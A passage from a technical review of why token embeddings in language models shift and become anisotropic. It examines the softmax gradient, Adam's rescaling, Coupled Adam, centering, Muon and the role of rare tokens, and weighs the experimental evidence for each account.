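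The rare-word mechanism therefore still holds without its proof from layer normalization, provided that the final hidden states have a common component. Whatever the source of that component, training drives the embeddings of rare words away from it. This explains why rare words lie together, but not why the whole vocabulary should shift. Kar proves that SGD does not change the average output embedding when the model has neither tied weights nor weight decay. Under those conditions, if the rare words move in one direction, the other words must move by the same total amount in the opposite direction.

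## Softmax gradients and the Adam optimizer

The rare-word mechanism does not explain the shift of the whole vocabulary. Two later papers trace it to individual training steps. In 2021, Biś and colleagues pointed to the softmax loss, which at every prediction pushes almost all the output embeddings in one direction. In 2025, Felix Stollenwerk and Tobias Stollenwerk objected in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that these pushes add up to zero over the vocabulary. They argued that the Adam optimizer causes the shift by rescaling the pushes unequally.

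### The gradient and the common enemy effect

For one prediction with correct token t, the loss in terms of the scores is L = −l_t + log Σ_j exp(l_j). When the score l_i rises slightly, the logarithm rises at the rate p_i, and if i is the correct token the first term falls at the rate 1. The score e_i · h changes with e_i at the rate h. Together,

gradient for e_i = (p_i − 1[i = t]) · h

where 1[i = t] equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent steps against the gradient. With learning rate η, the correct token's embedding moves by η(1 − p_t) · h, toward the hidden state, and every other embedding moves by −η p_i · h, directly away from it. Biś and colleagues called this the common enemy effect: the hidden state is the enemy that all the wrong tokens share.

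In the news articles Biś and colleagues examined, 85 tokens made up half of the text, while nearly 15,000 were needed to cover 98% of it. Two tokens picked at random from the vocabulary are therefore both incorrect at almost every prediction, and the gradient pushes both of their embeddings in the same direction. The researchers expected these pushes to accumulate into a common drift.

The common enemy differs from the uniformly negative direction of Gao and colleagues, which is a property of the whole set of hidden states once the rest of the model is fixed. The common enemy is a new vector at each prediction, and it also changes as the model learns. If the only hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they push an absent token along (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Neither push is a uniformly negative direction, since each has a zero dot product with one of the hidden states, but their sum, (−1, −1), is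 a uniformly negative direction. If the hidden states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) instead, no uniformly negative direction exists, but two absent tokens still receive the same pushes at the same moments and move together.

In the second case, however, the tokens do not get far. A token that has moved away from (1, 0) scores higher when the hidden state is (−1, 0), so its p_i is larger then and the opposite push is stronger. For a drift to last, the pushes must point the same way more often than not, which requires hidden states with a common component. Over a long training run, Gao and colleagues' account also needs this common component, so the two accounts are closer than Biś and colleagues suggested when they presented theirs as fundamentally different. Theirs does drop the unrealistic assumption that the rest of the model has finished training.

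### Eight models and 994 unused tokens

If the embeddings have merely drifted together, subtracting their mean should restore isotropy. Biś and colleagues tried this on eight models, all of which tie their weights:

| Model | Length of mean ÷ average length | I(W) | I(W) after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-uncased | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| BERT-base-cased | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
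| BERT-large-uncased | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| BERT-large-cased | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

RoBERTa-large, the exception, started out the least isotropic and reached only 0.64. Raising it to 0.96 also required removing the 11 directions with the most variance.

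The table is good evidence of a mean shift, but weaker evidence that the remaining cloud is round. If the centered embeddings have a bell-shaped spread with variance σ² along a direction, Z is proportional to exp(σ²/2) there. I(W) then depends on the difference between the largest and smallest variance in absolute terms:

I(W) ≈ exp(−(σ²_max − σ²_min)/2)

BERT-base-uncased has short embeddings, and their total variance after centering is only about 1.1 over 768 dimensions. An I(W) of 0.98 is compatible with one direction holding 4% of this variance, some 30 times an even share. RoBERTa-large has embeddings three times as long and a total variance after centering of about 12.6, so its I(W) of 0.64 corresponds to roughly 7% in one direction. Its centered embeddings are less evenly spread across directions than BERT's, but the difference is smaller than the gap between 0.64 and 0.98 suggests.

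Vector length also distorts the comparison before centering. RoBERTa-base and BERT-large-cased have nearly the same I(W), 0.50 and 0.52, but by the ratio formula their average cosines should be about 0.02 and 0.18. RoBERTa-base's vectors have therefore hardly shifted relative to their length.

Centering also did less for the embeddings' usefulness than for their isotropy. Biś and colleagues compared cosines between word embeddings with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.64 in RoBERTa-large, left it at 0.65 in the smallest GPT-2 and lowered it from 0.62 to 0.60 in BERT-base-cased. Tokens of similar frequency still clustered after centering, and a drift common to all tokens does not explain this.

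BERT's vocabulary gives more direct evidence of these pushes because it contains 994 placeholder tokens that never occurred in pretraining, either as input or as target. Every gradient they received therefore pushed them away from a hidden state. The rest of the vocabulary is ordered roughly from frequent to rare. The placeholders had an average cosine of 0.63 with a thousand tokens near the rare end and 0.27 with the thousand most frequent ones. The higher similarity to rare tokens agrees with what Land and Bartolo later found in much newer models. The positive cosine with frequent tokens is more informative about the vocabulary as a whole, because even these tokens, which often move toward hidden states, ended up on the same side as tokens that never did.

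### Why the pushes add up to zero

The common enemy effect counts how many tokens move each way but not how far they move. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk added up the gradients over the vocabulary:

Σ_i (p_i − 1[i = t]) · h = (1 − 1) · h = 0

The probabilities sum to 1 and only one token is correct, so the correct token's embedding moves toward h exactly as far as all the others together move away. These movements cancel for every prediction, and so for every batch. They also cancel with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of past gradients. Gradient descent therefore leaves the mean embedding where it started, as Kar also proved. It starts very close to the origin, because the mean of 50,000 random vectors is about 224 times shorter than a typical one.

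The softmax gradients sum to zero across the output embeddings because adding the same vector to every output embedding leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Lau and Su (2026) take this symmetry into account when they design optimizers in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*. With untied weights, such a shift does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along it. If something other than the gradient shifts all the embeddings together, the gradient will not move them back. Weight decay would slowly do so, but developers do not always apply it to embeddings.

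### How Adam unbalances them

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter: m, of its gradient, and v, of its squared gradient, called the second moment. After correcting both for their start at zero, it takes the step

step = −η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter with small gradients also has a small √v, so Adam enlarges its steps.

One step with three tokens is enough to break the balance. Let the predicted probabilities be p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), let the first token be correct, and take a coordinate in which h equals 1. In units of the learning rate, the embeddings move by

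| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Adam, first step | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

On the first step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so Adam keeps only the gradient's sign. The mean embedding moves away from the hidden state by a third of the learning rate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a batch of one prediction, it would move by almost the whole learning rate.

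On later steps, the second moment v depends on each token's history. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v at ten checkpoints in each of three models by running about 2 million tokens through the model with the learning rate set to zero. Linear fits of v against token frequency had an average R² of 0.85. At the same gradient, a token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore takes steps about 100 times larger.

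They also explained the proportionality. A token's average squared gradient combines predictions where it is the correct next token with those where it isn't, and both contributions grow roughly in proportion to the token's frequency. When the token is correct, the factor (1 − p_i)² hardly depends on frequency (R² = 0.003), but such predictions occur in proportion to it. When the token is wrong, the average of p_i² is roughly proportional to frequency (R² = 0.92).

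The R² of 0.85 mostly reflects the frequent tokens, because tens of thousands of rare tokens have frequencies close to zero. It does not show that the proportionality holds among rare tokens, but the argument does not depend on this, since unequal second moments are enough to break the zero sum. *Ember* (Shah, 2026), a paper on a low-memory optimizer for embeddings, provides independent evidence that they are very unequal. It reports a correlation of 0.976 between a token's frequency and the squared size of its gradient.

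Unequal steps allow the mean to move, but they don't explain why it would keep moving in the same direction. For example, a token might be the correct answer once in 1,000 steps, and the hidden states might be consistently positive in one coordinate. Under gradient descent, one large pull toward the hidden state can balance 999 small pushes away from it. Adam, however, scales down the large pull using a second moment that the pull itself has just increased. With the settings Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used (m keeps 90% of its old value at each step and v keeps 95%), the pull moves the embedding by a total of about 6 learning rates. The increase in the second moment fades over about 200 steps. After that, each of the remaining 800 or so pushes moves the embedding by nearly a full learning rate, however small the push is.

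*A Deafening Silence* (2026) found this enlargement in fine-tuned models. Tokens that are never the correct answer in the fine-tuning data receive small gradients of consistent sign. Their m and √v shrink together, so their steps approach the full learning rate. Raising ε should slow these tokens' updates more than those of the rest of the model, since ε matters only where √v is tiny. Raising it did selectively slow the drift of the output embeddings, which directly supports the mechanism, though the evidence comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

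Milligan (2025), in *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?*, traces much of Adam's advantage in language modeling to the same skewed token frequencies. Gradient descent learns rare tokens slowly, while Adam learns them about as readily as common ones. Developers cannot simply go back to gradient descent, because the rescaling that moves the mean embedding is also part of why Adam works.

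### The Coupled Adam experiments

To test their explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed only how Adam treats the embeddings. Their variant, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. All tokens then share one scaling factor per coordinate, so the steps from the output layer sum to zero again, while the overall step size stays close to Adam's.

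The smaller experiments follow the design of GPT-2. They cover 125, 355 and 760 million parameters and 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of web text, with three random seeds for every combination. The larger ones use a more recent architecture similar to Llama's, with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, and one run per setting. All the models tie their weights. In each pair below, the first figure is for standard Adam and the second for Coupled Adam:

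| Parameters | Tokens | I(W) | Length of mean | Length of mean ÷ average length | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 20B | 0.10 / 0.83 | 2.14 / 0.11 | 0.82 / 0.03 | 3.03 / 2.97 |
| 355M | 20B | 0.25 / 0.95 | 1.32 / 0.04 | 0.82 / 0.02 | 2.79 / 2.75 |
| 760M | 20B | 0.28 / 0.94 | 1.21 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.01 | 2.68 / 2.65 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.50 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.03 | 2.433 / 2.448 |
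| 1.3B | 105B | 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.23 | 0.43 / 0.09 | 2.278 / 2.277 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.51 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.06 | 2.257 / 2.273 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.34 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.49 | 0.41 / 0.14 | 2.131 / 2.129 |

Coupling the second moments removed most of the mean shift in every setting. In the 125-million-parameter model, the ratio formula implies an average cosine of about 0.67 with standard Adam and 0.001 with Coupled Adam. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models, because the runs in each pair differ in only one operation. It shows that most of the mean shift in these models requires unequal second moments.

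Other measurements also fit the mechanism. With standard Adam, the 125-million-parameter model's mean embedding had length 1.10 after 5 billion tokens, 1.58 after 10 billion and 2.14 after 20 billion. It was still growing, as one would expect if the loss does not pull it back. Rare tokens had longer embeddings with standard Adam (a correlation of −0.66 between length and frequency), but this relation reversed with Coupled Adam (+0.77). Even so, the drift is slow. A length of 2.14 is about 0.08 per coordinate, roughly a thousandth of the distance the mean would have covered if the entire vocabulary had moved at the full learning rate throughout. Most tokens get pulled back far more often than the one in the example above, because a batch of 100,000 tokens is twice the size of the vocabulary.

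Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embeddings using SGD with momentum. As expected from gradients that sum to zero, the mean embedding was never longer than 0.01, and I(W) stayed at 0.98 or higher. They had to multiply the embeddings' learning rate by 300 to 400 to make SGD competitive. At 20 billion tokens, SGD reached a loss of 3.00, better than standard Adam's 3.03 but worse than Coupled Adam's 2.97.

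Another of their ablations shows that I(W) can badly misrepresent a shift. They divided the shared second moment by 32, which made the embeddings' steps almost six times larger. I(W) fell to 0.01, far below the 0.10 of standard Adam, because the embeddings had grown very long. But the length of the mean embedding vector was only 0.06 times the average embedding length, which implies an average cosine of about 0.004. The same effect exaggerates the decline of Coupled Adam at large scale. In the longest 2.6-billion-parameter run, I(W) was only 0.65, but the average cosine should be about 0.02, compared with 0.17 for standard Adam.

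Coupled Adam had mixed effects on the loss. At 20 billion tokens, it lowered the loss in all three smaller models. Above a billion parameters, the loss was slightly higher when the amount of data was close to optimal for the computing budget, and accuracy on seven standard benchmarks also fell, from 0.451 to 0.441 in the 2.6-billion-parameter model. With four times as much data, the loss was lower by 0.001 and 0.002, differences too small to distinguish from chance with single runs. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the weaker results to batches five times larger, which leave fewer steps for the same data. This explanation is plausible if rare tokens need more steps once they lose Adam's boost, but the researchers did not test it.

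Coupled Adam both keeps the mean embedding near the origin and slows the learning of rare tokens relative to frequent ones, so the lower loss in the small models does not show that mean shift harms a model.

### The shift without weight tying

*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, a follow-up by Felix Stollenwerk, Anna Lokrantz and Niclas Hertzberg, separates the two changes. The researchers trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters on 13.1 billion tokens at seven learning rates, with and without weight tying. In some runs they subtracted the mean from the output embeddings after every step. With AdamW, a standard version of Adam that handles weight decay separately, the mean embedding grew long at high learning rates even when the weights were untied, so weight tying is not necessary for the shift.

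The harm they found comes from rounding errors. The average score over the vocabulary is μ · h, where μ is the mean embedding, so a long mean that lines up with the hidden states makes all the scores large. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but computers store large numbers less precisely. Suppose one token scores 128.5 and ten others score 128. The first should have a probability of 0.142, but if its score is rounded to 128, the probability drops to 0.091. At the highest learning rates, such errors can make training diverge. In the untied 221-million model, the loss averaged over the seven learning rates was 0.41 above its best value, and centering cut this excess to 0.06.

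Independent groups seem to have extended the theory more than repeated the experiment. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) adopts the explanation and connects it to growing scores and high learning rates. Lau and Su trained a model like the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with an optimizer that removes any common shift from the output layer's updates, and the scores grew less than with AdamW. This agrees with the theory, but their optimizer also differs from AdamW in other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of the shift.

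### Muon and other optimizers

Muon, a newer optimizer that several developers of large models have adopted, looks like a natural test. It treats the running average of the gradients as a matrix and sets all its singular values to 1. For a matrix D with one row per token, this amounts to

D · (DᵀD)^(−1/2)

The factor on the right mixes the coordinates in the same way for every token. Lau and Su show that if the rows of D sum to zero, they still do after this mixing. Kar likewise classifies Muon-type methods as conserving the mean output embedding, and optimizers that rescale each coordinate separately as not conserving it. In the three-token example, Muon's steps in the direction of h would be +0.80, −0.53 and −0.27, which sum to zero.

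In practice, models described as trained with Muon are not a test of this prediction, because standard implementations use Muon only for the hidden layers and leave the input and output embeddings to AdamW (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *MuonIO*). According to Shah, DeepSeek V4, a leading open model, also switched only its linear layers to Muon. If the Adam account is right, the output embeddings of such models should still drift.

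*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports more isotropic weights with Muon than with Adam, meaning that the singular values of the attention and feed-forward weights are more evenly spread. These matrices transform hidden states and contain no vectors for individual tokens, so the result is not evidence for or against a shift of the output embeddings.

Ma and colleagues propose an update for the embeddings that would better test the theory. It gives every token's step the same length, so the three tokens in the example would move by +1, −1 and −1 along the direction of h, as in Adam's first step. The theory predicts that the mean embedding would drift under this update too. They acknowledge that their analysis ignores the fact that a common shift leaves the softmax's output unchanged. In a 1-billion-parameter model with untied weights, their update lowered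 perplexity from 14.53 to 14.37 compared with a well-tuned mix of Muon and AdamW, but they did not measure the mean embedding. Lau and Su use a similar update and subtract its mean so that the tokens' steps again sum to zero.

### Where the explanation runs out

The zero-sum derivation covers only the gradient that reaches the embeddings through the output scores. The Coupled Adam models all tie their weights, so each embedding also receives a gradient through its use as an input, and those gradients need not sum to zero. *AF-Muon* (Lagzian, Halvachi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about optimizers for tied models. Shifting all the embeddings by the same vector in a tied model changes every token's input, so it can change the loss, and an optimizer should not automatically remove that shift.

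In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's longest run with Coupled Adam, the remaining shift grew to 0.14 times the average length. They suspect that weight tying causes this shift, but left the comparison with untied models to future work. Rounding is another possible cause, since they trained in 16-bit precision and, as Kar notes, low-precision arithmetic can itself break the zero sum.

Adam is not sufficient for a large shift either. Pythia's developers trained all its sizes with Adam, yet the I(W) values that Machina and Mercer measured in the larger models imply that the mean output embeddings are only about 0.2 to 0.3 long. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk regard Pythia's isotropy as consistent with their analysis because its weights are untied. Untying explains why the input embeddings are nearly isotropic, since they receive no gradient from the output scores, but not why the output embeddings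 shift so little, since Adam should act on them at full strength. Lower learning rates may partly explain the small shift in larger models, because the shift grows with the learning rate and developers usually reduce that rate as models get bigger.

The experiments on Coupled Adam and on centering measure embeddings, not the anisotropy of hidden states. Biś and colleagues suggested that the two reinforce each other: more similar embeddings would lead to more similar hidden states, which would in turn push the embeddings further in one direction. For a pure mean shift, the output layer cannot produce this feedback. The gradient that it sends back to the hidden state is

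gradient for h = Σ_i (p_i − 1[i = t]) · e_i

Adding the same vector μ to every e_i changes this sum by (1 − 1) · μ = 0. With untied weights and exact arithmetic, a shift in the output embeddings therefore does not change the gradients for the rest of the model, so it cannot make the model's hidden states anisotropic.

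## Token frequency and the structure of language data

The rare-word account and the Adam account both start from the fact that some tokens are far more common than others. According to Zipf's law, the r-th most frequent token in a large body of text occurs about 1/r times as often as the most frequent one. If text followed the law exactly, the most frequent 1% of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens would make up 63% of the text. Real text is more skewed. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), which proposes giving every layer direct access to the token's identity, puts the share of the top 1% at about 80%.

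Jaiswal and colleagues counted tokens in WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, and scaled the counts up to a training run of 200 billion tokens. A token that occurs once in the collection would occur about 1,660 times in the run, and the most common tokens would occur a million times as often, or 1.66 billion times each. They present these counts as numbers of updates, which exaggerates the gap, because a token gets one update per batch however often it occurs there. With their batches of 16,384 tokens, the run has about 12 million steps, so the most common tokens get about 7,400 times as many updates as the rarest.

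These figures apply to input embeddings in a model with untied weights, where only the tokens in the current batch receive a gradient. A rare token's output embedding gets as many updates as a common one's, but nearly all of them push it away from hidden states.

Papers on frequency often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence: that a token's frequency determines where its embedding lies, that rare tokens make the embeddings of all tokens anisotropic, and that a less skewed training signal would remove the anisotropy. A correlation between frequency and position supports only the first claim. To show that rare tokens affect common ones, researchers must change how rare tokens are trained and then measure the common ones. Even if rare tokens affect the rest, anisotropy could remain under a less skewed signal because it could also have another cause.

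Much evidence links a token's frequency to its position in embedding space, from the leading directions of word2vec to the unused tokens in BERT. But the relation varies with the model and its training settings. In a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, Jaiswal and colleagues found that embedding length increased steadily with token frequency, and that the embeddings of rare tokens shrank as training continued. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that rare tokens had longer embeddings with standard Adam, and that changing the optimizer reversed the relation.

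### Do rare tokens affect the rest of the vocabulary?

In *Rare Words Degenerate All Words*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) argued that rare words cause the whole problem. They trained a translation transformer on the same English-German data as Gao and colleagues but froze the embedding of every word that makes up less than a millionth of the text. The average cosine similarity over the vocabulary fell from 0.528 to 0.023, and BLEU rose from 27.3 to 28.0.

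Some of this drop is automatic. Frozen embeddings keep their random starting directions, which are nearly perpendicular to everything else, so every pair that includes one has a cosine of about zero. This would explain the whole drop only if the frozen words made up about 79% of the vocabulary. Better evidence comes from another run, in which Yu and colleagues froze the rare words for only the first 8,000 steps and then let them train. The dot products among common words and among medium-frequency words rose steeply once the rare words began to move.

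Yu and colleagues' mathematical argument covers only pairs of rare words. Once two rare embeddings both have negative dot products with most hidden states, each further push away from those states increases the dot product between them. They observed that the effect spreads to common words but did not derive it. One possible explanation is that the softmax gradients for all the output embeddings sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, if 90 rare tokens each move one unit away from the shared component of the hidden states, the other 10 tokens must move an average of nine units toward it. The common tokens then also become more alike, though they end up opposite the rare ones. The unused tokens in BERT lie on the same side as the common tokens, so this cannot be the only explanation.

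In the revised version of 2022, *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, they split the gradient of a rare token r into three parts according to which token t is correct at each position:

gradient for e_r = −Σ_{t = r} (1 − p_r) · h  (a)
  + Σ_{t common} p_r · h  (b)
  + Σ_{t another rare token} p_r · h  (c)

Training moves a rare token's embedding against its gradient, so part (a) pulls the embedding toward the hidden states that precede its own token. Part (b) pushes it away from the hidden states that precede common tokens, and part (c) pushes it away from those that precede other rare tokens. Yu and colleagues blocked parts of this gradient in separate training runs of a six-layer model with 42 million parameters and identified part (b) as the cause of the degeneration. Blocking part (b) also reduced the model's perplexity on rare tokens almost tenfold. This result is consistent with the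 form of the gradient, because part (b) pushes all rare tokens away from the same large set of hidden states, while part (c) helps to separate them from one another.

Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, multiplies the pushes by factors between 0 and 1. One gate shrinks part (b), more strongly for rarer tokens. Another shrinks part (c), but only for tokens that are rare even within the rare group. Part (a) and the gradients for the hidden states stay as they were. The method also updates its list of rare tokens as training proceeds. Yu and colleagues tested it in a 24-layer model of the GPT-2 design, trained from scratch on WikiText-103:

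| | Standard training | Gradient gating |
|---|---|---|
| I(W), all tokens | 0.377 | 0.813 |
| I(W), common tokens | 0.510 | 0.702 |
| I(W), medium tokens | 0.330 | 0.714 |
| I(W), rare tokens | 0.278 | 0.813 |
| Perplexity | 15.51 | 15.51 |
| Distinct tokens predicted | 13,143 | 13,737 |

I(W) was 0.367 without the gate on part (b), no better than with standard training, but it was still 0.701 without the gate on part (c).

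The figures for common tokens are the most informative because the gates act only on the gradients of rare tokens. I(W) among common tokens still rose from 0.51 to 0.70, which supports the claim that rare tokens affect the other tokens' embeddings. However, I(W) also rises when embeddings get shorter without changing direction, and each figure comes from a single run. Average cosines within each group would have shown whether the directions changed.

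The practical benefits are harder to judge. Correlation with human ratings of word similarity rose on all four tests, in one case from 0.35 to 0.65. The smallest gain, from 0.32 to 0.36, was on the test of rare words, which the method was meant to help. BLEU on English-to-German translation rose from 27.30 to 28.70 for the base transformer and from 28.40 to 29.81 for the larger one, but the baseline scores were published in 2017 and were not rerun. Zhang and colleagues had already repeated the cosine-penalty experiment and shown how much a gain can shrink when the baseline runs in the same software.

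Yu and colleagues analyze training as if it used plain gradient descent, but they trained with Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor in a token's gradient. Gating can therefore work only by shrinking the pushes relative to the pulls, which it leaves at full strength. Coupled Adam also reduces how far rare tokens move, so the rare-word and Adam accounts fit together rather well. The pushes move rare tokens in a consistent direction, and Adam enlarges the steps.

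### Spreading the training signal

Another way to test the role of frequency is to give rare tokens more of the training signal. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely et al., 2024) does this by changing the training targets. Normally the correct token has a target probability of 1 and every other token has 0. In this method, the correct token has 1 − α, and the remaining α goes mostly to tokens that play similar grammatical roles.

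The similarity between two tokens was the cosine between their part-of-speech counts, which record how often each token served as a noun, a verb or one of ten other parts of speech in the training text. "The" is almost always a determiner, so it resembles few other tokens. "Blind" can be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and it resembles more than half the vocabulary. The baseline was ordinary label smoothing, which spreads a probability α evenly over all the other tokens.

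The effect on the output embeddings follows from the gradient. With q_i for the target probability of token i,

gradient for e_i = (p_i − q_i) · h

An incorrect token's embedding now moves away from the hidden state only when the token's predicted probability exceeds its target, and toward it when the probability is below the target. With α = 0.2 spread evenly over the 8,192 tokens in this experiment, the target is about 1 in 41,000. Training therefore no longer pushes an absent token's probability toward zero, so the token's best embedding is no longer at infinity, as it was in Gao and colleagues' theorem. The gradients still sum to zero over the vocabulary because the targets and the predictions each sum to 1.

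Diehl Martinez and colleagues trained an eight-layer encoder similar to RoBERTa on a corpus of about 10 million words resembling the language that children hear. To measure frequency bias, they used BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. In one pair, "Grace's piano teachers are known" is correct and "Grace's piano teachers are replied" is not. A model passes if it rates the correct sentence as more likely. Frequency bias is the accuracy on pairs where the correct sentence has much the more common words, minus the accuracy on pairs where it has much the rarer ones. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine between hidden states, averaged over all eight layers:

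| Training | Frequency bias (points) | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.8 | 0.513 |
| Even smoothing, α = 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.402 |
| Even smoothing, α = 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.403 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.397 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.338 |
| Syntactic, α falling from 0.2 to 0 | 7.4 | 0.399 |
| Syntactic, α falling from 0.5 to 0 | 5.7 | 0.345 |
| Syntactic, α falling from 0.8 to 0 | 5.2 | 0.310 |

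Every kind of smoothing reduced both frequency bias and anisotropy. Changing only the training target made the model's hidden states less alike, which goes further than the experiments on embeddings. But syntactic smoothing with α = 0.5 eliminated the frequency bias and still left an average cosine of 0.34, so the experiment does not support the claim that removing the effect of frequency removes anisotropy.

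Diehl Martinez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between frequency bias and anisotropy, using several checkpoints of each model from the second half of training. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so there are fewer independent observations than checkpoints. Across the eight finished models in the table, the correlation is 0.60, but it drops to 0.16 without the standard model. Smoothing lowers both frequency bias and anisotropy, but among the smoothed models the two are only weakly related. The model with the lowest average cosine has a frequency bias of 5.2 points, about the same as the evenly smoothed model with α = 0.2, whose average cosine is 0.40.

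It is also unclear whether spreading the signal to rare tokens caused the drop in anisotropy. Smoothing discourages confident predictions in general, so training pushes the model less toward large scores. Uniform smoothing, which ignores grammar, achieved more than half of the largest reduction in average cosine. Results on other tasks were mixed. With α = 0.5, syntactic smoothing raised the overall BLiMP score from 71.4 to 72.1 but lowered accuracy on MNLI, a test of logical inference between sentences, from 69.6 to 67.2.

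### Frequency and movement during training

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different link between frequency and anisotropy. In this theory, anisotropy starts with common tokens, because training confines their vectors to a small region where only a few directions are visible.

They first measured how much each token's input embedding moves during training. For every token, they took its embedding at a series of checkpoints after warm-up, computed the center of these positions and averaged the distances from it. In four Pythia and two SmolLM2 models, the correlation between this average distance and the logarithm of the token's frequency was about −0.5, so more common tokens tended to move less. In EuroBERT, a family of multilingual encoders, the correlation was about −0.2 for the model with 210 million parameters and 0.1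 for the one with 610 million.

Bernas and colleagues treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect, since the smallest and largest distances in the larger EuroBERT model still change slightly with frequency as expected. They suggest that EuroBERT's high masking rate (half of all tokens) or its balanced sampling of languages weakens the link. They test neither explanation, and balancing languages does not remove the skew in token frequencies within each language. The theory predicts a negative correlation, so 0.1 has the wrong sign, and even −0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance in movement unexplained.

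An embedding can be far, on average, from the center of its path either because it drifts steadily in one direction or because it jumps around a fixed point. Bernas and colleagues interpret the distance as random scatter around a settled position, but the embeddings of rare tokens may simply not have converged yet, and Adam gives them larger steps. The movement of Pythia's input embeddings depends on token frequency, but Machina and Mercer found these embeddings nearly isotropic, which counts against a direct link between the movement and anisotropy.

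### The curvature argument

The theory assumes that, near each token's ideal position, the vectors lie on a smooth surface with bounded curvature and fewer dimensions than the full space. It also assumes that vectors become rarer as straight-line distance from the ideal position increases, especially for frequent tokens. Bernas and colleagues cite evidence that token embeddings do not form a single smooth surface, so they assume smoothness only within small neighborhoods.

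The argument starts from the difference between distance along a surface and distance straight through space. If r is the distance along the surface and t the straight-line distance, then for small r

t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12

where κ measures how sharply the surface bends in that direction. On a sphere of radius 1, a path of length 1 covers a straight-line distance of only 0.96. To get equally far from the starting point in a straight line, one must travel farther along the surface in a curved direction than in a flat one. A sample taken at a fixed straight-line distance may therefore contain more vectors from the curved directions. Bernas and colleagues give the relative density in a direction as

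1 + t² · [4R + (k + 2)κ] / 24

where k is the number of dimensions of the surface and R its Ricci curvature, which describes how areas on the surface differ from those on a flat one.

The sign in front of 4R should be negative. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, the area within a straight-line distance t of any point is exactly πt², the same as on a flat sheet, so there is no excess. But for a sphere of radius 1, where k = 2 and R = κ = 1, the formula predicts 8% too many vectors at t = 0.5. With the sign corrected, the two curvature terms cancel. So the claim that curved directions are overrepresented is true for some surfaces, such as a cylinder, but not for all.

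The next step still holds after this correction because the effect of curvature, whatever its sign, shrinks with t² and almost disappears when the vectors stay close to the center. A small enough patch of any smooth surface looks flat. If common tokens stay close to their ideal positions, their vectors vary almost entirely within the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface at that point.

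Bernas and colleagues then argue that gradients reinforce this. They split each vector's displacement from the center into a part within the tangent space, of size t, and a part perpendicular to it, of size about √κ · t²/2. At t = 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1, the perpendicular part is a twentieth of the tangent part. A layer's weight gradient is a product of the layer's input and the error signal from the loss, so inputs that vary mostly in tangent directions should produce updates mostly in those directions. The layers would then respond more strongly to tangent directions, and the next gradients would be even larger in those directions. Attention should add to the imbalance, since its scores multiply two such vectors.

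This is plausible, but the proof has a gap. It shows that the tangent part of the gradient is at most of order t and the perpendicular part at most of order t², then concludes that the ratio of the perpendicular part to the tangent part is at most of order t. This does not follow from the two upper limits, because the tangent part can be far below its limit, and even smaller than the perpendicular part, if the tangent contributions from different examples cancel. The self-reinforcing loop is also unproven, since it rests on an argument about what training would tend to do.

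Flat neighborhoods alone do not make the whole vocabulary anisotropic. If the tangent spaces of different tokens pointed in many directions, the cloud as a whole could still be nearly isotropic. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the tangent directions of common tokens attract those of other tokens through the layers that all tokens share, but they do not prove it. Even if they are right, the theory explains only why variance is concentrated in few directions. It describes displacements from a center but not where that center lies, so a mean shift needs another explanation.

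### Testing gradients against activations

To test the theory, Bernas and colleagues examined ten models, including EuroBERT, OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM2. They estimated the tangent space from hidden states because it can't be observed directly. For a chosen token and layer, they pooled the hidden states from checkpoints in the first 30% of training, subtracted their mean and found the few directions with the most variance. They then computed the gradients and compared their energy, or squared size, in these directions with their energy in an equal number of perpendicular directions.

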